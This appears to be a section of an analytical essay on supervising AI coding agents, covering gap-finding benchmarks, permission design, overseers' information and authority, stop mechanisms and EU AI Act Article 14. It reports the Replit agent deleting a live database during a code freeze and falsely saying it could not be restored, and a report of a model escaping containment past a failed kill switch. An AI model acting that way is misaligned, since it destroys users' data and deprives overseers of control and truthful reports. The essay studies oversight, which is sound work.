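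Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when to ask. They planted 1,131 gaps in 300 tasks, usually three to five per task, and gave agents a tool that answered any question aimed at one of the gaps. With full information, the four models solved 86–91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5–39 percent. On software tasks, the success rate fell from 67–85 percent to 1–9 percent.

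Those scores understate the agents' judgment. An agent passed only if it resolved every gap, and one with a 60 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, found 61 percent of the gaps in them. On the software tasks, no model found more than about 36 percent. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones have replaced them.

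Trinh and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions without opening the databases. It found only 11 percent of the gaps, so most of them became visible only during the work. This supports Cherns's view that designers can't settle everything in advance, but it also means that an agent needs some way to stop and ask questions partway through a task.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56 percent of the first instructions left out something the work turned out to need. In their main example, which could also arise in the online shop, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge those customers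 twice.

They then built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. On their first submission, eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with partial instructions than with full ones. This drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work, because the partial instructions covered at most one of the five requirements in 89 percent of the tasks.

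The agents often had the information they needed. In 25 of 100 failed runs, the agent followed its own rule instead of one that the project documented. In another 21, the tests the agent ran reported the violation, but the agent never fixed it. More documentation would not have prevented those failures. Asking three of the models to plan before they acted didn't raise their success rate either, because they tended to stop exploring too early and then carry out an incomplete plan.

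### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. By his account, the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

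Lemkin had already stated the essential limit, so another instruction would probably not have helped. A written limit works only if the agent interprets it correctly and keeps following it. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the live database, the data will remain even if the agent misreads the instruction.

Even a small failure rate can make a violation likely over many tasks. With complete instructions, the agents in Huang's study kept within the limits in 98.7 percent of runs. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 tasks, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.987²⁰⁰, or about 93 percent. The risk per task is probably lower in practice, because Huang's tasks included deliberate temptations to break the limits, but a company may run far more than 200 tasks.

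Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It was also working on a mode in which users could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything. Both changes restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on it to follow instructions, and the second amounts to a code freeze that the software enforces.

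Permissions can't express every limit, however. Software can prevent an agent from deleting records, but it can't easily enforce an instruction to delete only what nobody will miss. Separating the databases also moves the risk to the moment when an approved change goes live, since someone must eventually be able to change the live database. And a single incident can't show how often stated limits fail.

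### Cleaning up old customer records

Suppose the online shop has 30,000 customers who haven't ordered anything for three years. Unknown to whoever writes the request, 300 of them still have money on gift cards. The shop could give the job to an agent in three ways:

1. **Goal only.** "Clean up old customer records."
2. **Every step prescribed.** The agent selects customers whose last order was more than three years ago, sorts them by date and deletes them in batches of 500, asking for approval before each batch.
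3. **Goal with enforced limits.** The agent has to reduce the personal data the shop holds on former customers and keep whatever the shop still owes them or must keep by law. It chooses its own method. Its account can archive records but not delete them. It must stop if a record has money attached or belongs to a category the request doesn't mention. At the end, it must supply a count for each category and a sample of records with reasons, alongside an automatic log that it can't edit.

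An agent given only the goal has to decide what "old" and "clean up" mean. It might merge duplicates, or it might delete all 30,000 records and accurately report that it removed every inactive customer. The overseer then has to work out what the request should have specified, when the gift-card balances may already be gone. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests catching such gaps earlier by giving the same specification to two engineers or two models and checking whether the results agree. If one archives the records and the other deletes them, the request lacks something essential. But two models may make the same wrong assumption, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement.

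If the procedure prescribes every step, the overseer gets 60 prompts, each listing 500 customers. She has little basis for refusing any of them, since each batch follows the procedure. If the shop introduced gift cards after the procedure was written, the agent will erase 300 balances without breaking a rule, and the log will record that she approved every batch. If someone has renamed a column in the database, the agent must either stop or improvise, and the procedure doesn't specify which.

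The third version leaves the overseer the decisions that need judgment. She chooses what to inspect, settles the cases the agent has set aside, and decides whether the archived records should be permanently deleted. If the agent overlooks the gift cards, the shop can still restore the customers' records. But a random sample of 50 records may miss the mistake, because only one percent of the customers have gift cards and the chance of including even one of them is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). She would need about 300 records for a 95 percent chance. Since nobody has told her how to inspect the records, she can search for unspent balances instead.

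The third version can also fail because its limits cover only the harms someone thought of. Suppose some former customers have asked the shop never to contact them. If archiving a record hides that request from the marketing software, the shop may start writing to them, even though the agent stayed within its permissions. The stopping conditions can be badly chosen too. If they stop the agent for every missing phone number, the overseer will soon be answering as many prompts as in the second version.

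The third version is longer than the first and takes more time to write, so a minimal specification isn't necessarily short. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words and treating any behavior it doesn't describe as deliberately undefined. This is good advice for methods, where the agent's choice may not matter, but it is risky for limits, given how Huang's agents behaved when nobody had stated any.

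### Do better agents need fewer instructions?

One reply is that all this will matter less as agents improve. A capable agent doesn't need to be told how to sort a list, and it may work out that gift cards are important. Some evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues judged that agents could have inferred from the project itself 52 percent of the useful requirements that users added later. Telling agents to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than as the complete specification, raised the share of requirements they met on the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points.

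Developers can also train agents to ask for clarification. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to ask better questions and succeed more often, and the gains carried over between database and software tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases. Its test measured whether the agent asked before answering, which is easier than noticing a gap in the instructions partway through a long task.

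But an agent that carries out complete instructions well may not be good at filling gaps. In Huang's study, the two models that did best with complete instructions came fourth and fifth out of five when the instructions had gaps. Their completion rates were also about 6 to 7 percentage points higher when nobody stated the limits, and every extra completion broke a limit. A more capable agent can find more routes to a goal, including routes that nobody thought to forbid. Whether it needs fewer stated limits depends on whether its understanding of what people would object to improves as fast as its ability to find new routes.

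Some information isn't in the project. If agents could have inferred 52 percent of the later requirements, the other 48 percent had to come from the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that people can't state in advance everything that might matter to them and tend to leave out what seems obvious. So a request can be ambiguous even to an agent that could carry out every interpretation of it perfectly. A more capable agent may ask a better question about the gift cards, but if keeping old balances costs the shop money, someone with authority over that money has to decide how long to honor them.

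So the reply is strongest for instructions about method, which Herbst and Cherns also wanted designers to specify least. It is weaker for goals, since an agent can infer only some of them. It is weakest for permissions, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes can still make a serious one. A shop that finds its agent reliable could reasonably drop most of the prescribed steps but still withhold permission to delete customer records.

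## Do overseers have the information, authority and kind of job they need?

The online shop can deny the agent permission to delete customer records, but it can't set permissions to prevent harm that nobody foresaw. To limit that harm, the shop relies on a person who follows the agent's work and steps in. But the shop may give this job to someone who learns about trouble too late or can't do anything about it.

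Cherns's principles of information flow, boundary location, multifunctionality and support congruence all concern the overseer's position. In 1987 he added power and authority, the principle that people responsible for a result should have authority over the resources it requires. Together, these principles predict that a person who is responsible for an agent but lacks timely information or the power to act won't oversee it effectively.

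Part of this prediction is true by definition, since a developer who can't stop an agent won't stop it. The prediction is more interesting for reviewers who have only some of the information or authority they need, such as one who gets a warning ten minutes late, or one who is allowed to halt a release but expects her manager to complain. Only evidence can show whether they miss many more errors than other reviewers do.

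### Responsibility without control

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** They can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
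- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation to recognize a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. So an overseer who lacks one of them isn't morally responsible for what she failed to prevent, even if her job description makes her answerable for it.

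All four conditions are necessary, so one weak condition can make oversight fail even when the other three are strong. Suppose each holds in 90 percent of the situations where the overseer needs to act, independently of the others. All four then hold in 66 percent (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If she has the information she needs in 30 percent of those situations instead, the figure falls to 22 percent. A stop button that always worked would raise it to only 24 percent, but getting her the information twice as often would raise it to 44 percent. In practice the conditions probably aren't independent, since a tired person also takes in less information.

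Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument and did not test them. They deliberately left terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague so that the conditions would suit many settings. As a result, an analyst can say after any failure that the overseer's knowledge was insufficient. A company that wants to make predictions from the conditions has to state beforehand what the overseer needs to know and how soon.

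*Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theory published by Grote, Parker and Crowston in 2026, argues that people's control should match their accountability. People have control if they understand what is happening and can influence it predictably. They are accountable if they have to justify their conduct to someone who can judge it and perhaps impose consequences. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to do so. The two can be mismatched when a reviewer has to answer for an agent she can't stop, or when a manager sets the agent's limits but never has to answer for the damage. Sometimes the manager causes both mismatches by passing the accountability down to the reviewer.

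Grote and colleagues think accountability should move from users to developers as AI systems become harder for users to control. Users can answer for a system's results as long as they can understand and correct it, and they need its developers to give them the means. When users can't do this, the developers should answer for the results. Developers can recover some control by freezing a system so it stops learning, or by confining it to familiar conditions, such as well-lit photographs for a face recognition system. If senior managers push for systems that even the developers can't control, those managers should be accountable. On this view, a developer at the shop could fairly answer for the permissions she chose, but not for a flaw in the model's training.

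| What the overseer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Grote and colleagues | Cherns |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be able to change what happens | Causal power | Control | Power and authority |
| To know enough in time | Epistemic access | Control | Information flow |
| To be in a fit state to act | Self-control | No direct equivalent | Design and human values |
| To want to act | Fitting intentions | Accountability | Support congruence |

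Grote and colleagues build on sociotechnical principles, so their agreement with Cherns is not independent confirmation. The three accounts differ most over what makes people willing to act. Cherns relied on good jobs and supportive management, while Grote and colleagues rely on accountability, which can backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides a system may choose not to override it if she can't easily explain her doubts. A company could reduce this problem by also asking for a brief reason when she approves, although that would take more of her time.

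Grote and colleagues report that few studies have examined people who are accountable for things they can't control. In the research they describe, accountability caused less stress when people had more say over their own work. It reduced biases in decisions only when the decision-makers understood those biases, which fits the condition about knowledge. Neither finding shows how many of an AI agent's errors an overseer would catch.

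Alibaba's customer service experiment comes closer. Supervisors there did badly with frustrated customers, whom the algorithm tended to bring to them late. The principle of information flow predicts this for people who have authority but don't get information in time. But those customers would probably have given lower ratings anyway.

In a better test, researchers would plant a harmful action in an agent's run and randomly vary whether the overseer gets a warning immediately or ten minutes later, and whether she can halt the agent herself or has to ask a manager. If Cherns's principles are right, the authority to halt should help much more when the warning is early. If inattention is the whole problem, authority should make little difference. Researchers would also have to check whether people with more authority simply pay more attention.

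### Overseers who go back to doing the work

An overseer can also fail by doing a different job from the one the organization had in mind. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people experienced in grading student work. Two groups of three came from computer science and two from psychology. An AI model had graded 41 answers to each of two exercises, and the participants had 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer, to check its grades against sample solutions. They then discussed the experience and, in a second session, designed an oversight interface on paper.

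Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating. One said, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything." Some felt useless, bored or tired. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as unusual answers or those with no points or full points. One participant who focused on saving students from failing unfairly had a better experience than the rest.

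Faas and colleagues identified four needs: a clear role, insight into how the AI reaches its decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people and with the AI. They combined these with SMART, a model of work design in which good work is stimulating, can be mastered, allows some autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they drew up 12 points for designers to consider, including the variety of skills that overseers use and feedback on what their interventions changed.

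Much of this agrees with Cherns, but the paper designs complicate the principle of power and authority. Some participants left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them, because the chance to change a grade drew them back into grading. An overseer may do better with the power to stop work or send it back than to redo it. The participants had also been free to choose their own method, as minimal critical specification recommends, but this was of limited use while they were unsure what their job was.

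The study shows how a few people experienced 20 minutes of unfamiliar work. Faas and colleagues did not report how many wrong grades the participants caught. They also did not vary anyone's authority, workload or incentives, so the 12 points remain untested. Practiced overseers might not slip back into grading, and the shortage of time may have caused as much of the frustration as the unclear role did. The findings' close fit with work design theory only weakly supports that theory, because the researchers had it in mind when they sorted the comments into themes.

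Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for making the overseer's role clearer. It separates the work that an AI system does or assists (the task layer) from the job of watching over that work (the oversight layer). Each layer has its own goals, people, technology and organization. In one example, a radiologist and an AI tool in the task layer look for bleeding in brain scans. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance. Overseers repeat a cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

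Under the framework, monitoring depends on whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention depends on whether they are able to act and whether any available action would work in the circumstances. Checking each of these conditions is more useful than asking whether a human is in the loop, because each failure has a different remedy. If the shop's log never recorded the agent's command, more training won't help the reviewer. If the command is there but hard to spot among thousands of others, the shop could highlight it.

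Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that neither of the two official overseers might take responsibility. So the template can expose a gap on paper, but the researchers didn't compare how many errors people caught with and without it.

One person can have roles in both layers. At the shop, the developer who requested the payment fix also approves the agent's commands. Sterz and colleagues warn that this can create role conflict. Their example is a manager who has to invite only the best job candidates and also correct unfair recommendations from the AI system that helps choose them. Similarly, a developer who wants the payment fix released today has a reason to accept it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing overseers who don't benefit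 when the agent's output is approved.

But the developer also knows best what she asked for, and a colleague with no stake in the fix may lack that knowledge. Cherns's principle of boundary location suggests keeping their incentives separate while sharing information. The colleague could make the final decision after reading the request, the plan and an automatic log, and could ask the developer about anything unclear. This is an inference from the principle, and it takes a second person's time.

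### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for the company's models during research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that, during research, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

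The central system gives OpenAI's staff causal power if it works when they need it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) had reported in September that a kill switch at the company failed.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide that it is serious. According to eWeek's August report *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, or the flagged process stops. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take 7 more actions during a 35-second halt and 360 during a 30-minute investigation. Halving the halt time would prevent three or four of these actions and halving the investigation would prevent 180, but neither would prevent actions taken before the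 alert.

Under the 30-minute rule, the process stops unless someone can show that it is safe. This is an important advantage, because an employee with doubts doesn't have to win an argument first. The automatic stop for internet access removes the 30-minute delay as well, because the company can state that condition in advance and software can detect it. The shop has no equally simple signal that its agent has misunderstood a refund. To notice that, someone has to understand both the code and the request.

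People may also hesitate to use a power they have. Suppose a shop loses 1 point for any pause and 20 points for a harmful change that a pause would have prevented. The shop should want a pause whenever the chance of harm is above 5 percent. But if the reviewer personally loses 4 points for an unnecessary pause and 10 for harm that she lets through, she will wait until the chance is above about 29 percent (4/14). Changes with a risk between 5 and 29 percent will go ahead, even if she is alert and well informed.

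Grote and colleagues say organizations can make sure users aren't penalized for overriding an AI system. This would make the reviewer more willing to pause the agent, possibly too willing, since she would face no consequences for the delay. To address this, the shop could review the total number of pauses each month without blaming her for any single one.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these conditions into law, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Systems that screen job applicants are an example, while a coding agent that repairs a shop's checkout would probably not qualify. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the 2024 text, which Sterz and colleagues analyze,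 providers must enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

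Under Article 26(2), deployers, the organizations that use these systems, must separately give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duties fall on companies, not on individual reviewers. Under the 2024 text, they were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the start to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

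The Act covers overseers' information and power better than their motives. Sterz and colleagues find little in it about fitting intentions, although they expect its large penalties to encourage compliance. A reviewer could have a working stop button but lose part of her bonus whenever she presses it. Sterz and colleagues also criticize Article 14 for mixing concrete requirements with vague ones. An inspector can easily check whether a stop button exists, but not whether the overseer understands the system's limits, so companies may put more effort into the first.

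Requiring oversight doesn't show that it works, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research on whether it does as mixed. In some studies people caught automated systems' errors, and in others they accepted them. Critics want proof that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them. A more encouraging result comes from software that offers a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum chance that the set includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the software decides alone, and otherwise a person chooses. On certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from the set. This supports giving people selected information instead of everything the system produces, although code rarely has a short list of possible answers.

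### A reviewer's job at the online shop

Suppose the shop's agent delivers 12 changes a day and each needs a 30-minute review. The shop could give all six hours of review to one person, who would do little else. Dividing the reviews between two developers, at three hours each, would be closer to Cherns's principles.

Nobody would schedule meetings or support work during those three hours, and changes that didn't fit would wait until the next day. The two developers would regularly swap between the payment code and the rest of the site, and each would spend an hour a day writing code without the agent. Warnings would reach them before their manager and would come with the request and the agent's plan. Either could halt the agent or a release without permission, and a mistaken halt would not count against them. Their manager would spend less time approving changes and more on the agent's standing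 instructions, much as the deputies on Durham's composite panel turned to safety and supplies.

| Part of the job | Evidence from other work | For people overseeing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings, with the request and plan | Not separately tested in the mines or factories | Inferred; Alibaba's late alerts fit, but nobody randomized their timing |
| Protected review time | Not separately tested in the mines or factories | Inferred from the limit on reviewers' hours |
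| Rotation | Compared in Durham, where absence was lower on the panel that rotated more | Inferred |
| Some direct work | Tested in factories, where operators who fixed faults reduced downtime | Inferred |
| Right to halt without penalty | Not separately tested in the mines or factories | Inferred |

The parts of this job have some support elsewhere, but nobody has tested them together. Rotation is the part most likely to cause trouble, because people who rotate may know each area less well. The shop could suspend rotation for major changes to the payment code, as the miners on No. 2 Panel did for the riskiest jobs.

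To test the job, the shop could plant errors and compare how many the developers catch under the old and new arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge performance. Developers judged this way might start halting the agent over anything that looked like a planted error. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce this risk, though a team of two offers little anonymity.

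The new arrangement doesn't add any review hours, since two people reviewing for three hours each replace one person reviewing for six. The extra time goes to the other parts of the job. Suppose each developer spends an hour a day writing code that the agent could have produced with ten minutes of her attention. The shop then loses 50 minutes per developer, or 100 minutes a day. If handovers and learning each other's areas take another 30 minutes, the total is 130. If an error takes ten hours to fix, the arrangement makes up the lost time by preventing one such error every four or five working days, or about one in every 55 changes.

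That wouldn't be worthwhile for changes to button wording, but it could easily be for payment code, where a single fault might charge hundreds of customers twice. The hour of direct work is the hardest part to judge, because it is meant to prevent a loss of skill that might take years to appear. A one-month trial would show all the time it takes but miss most of that benefit.
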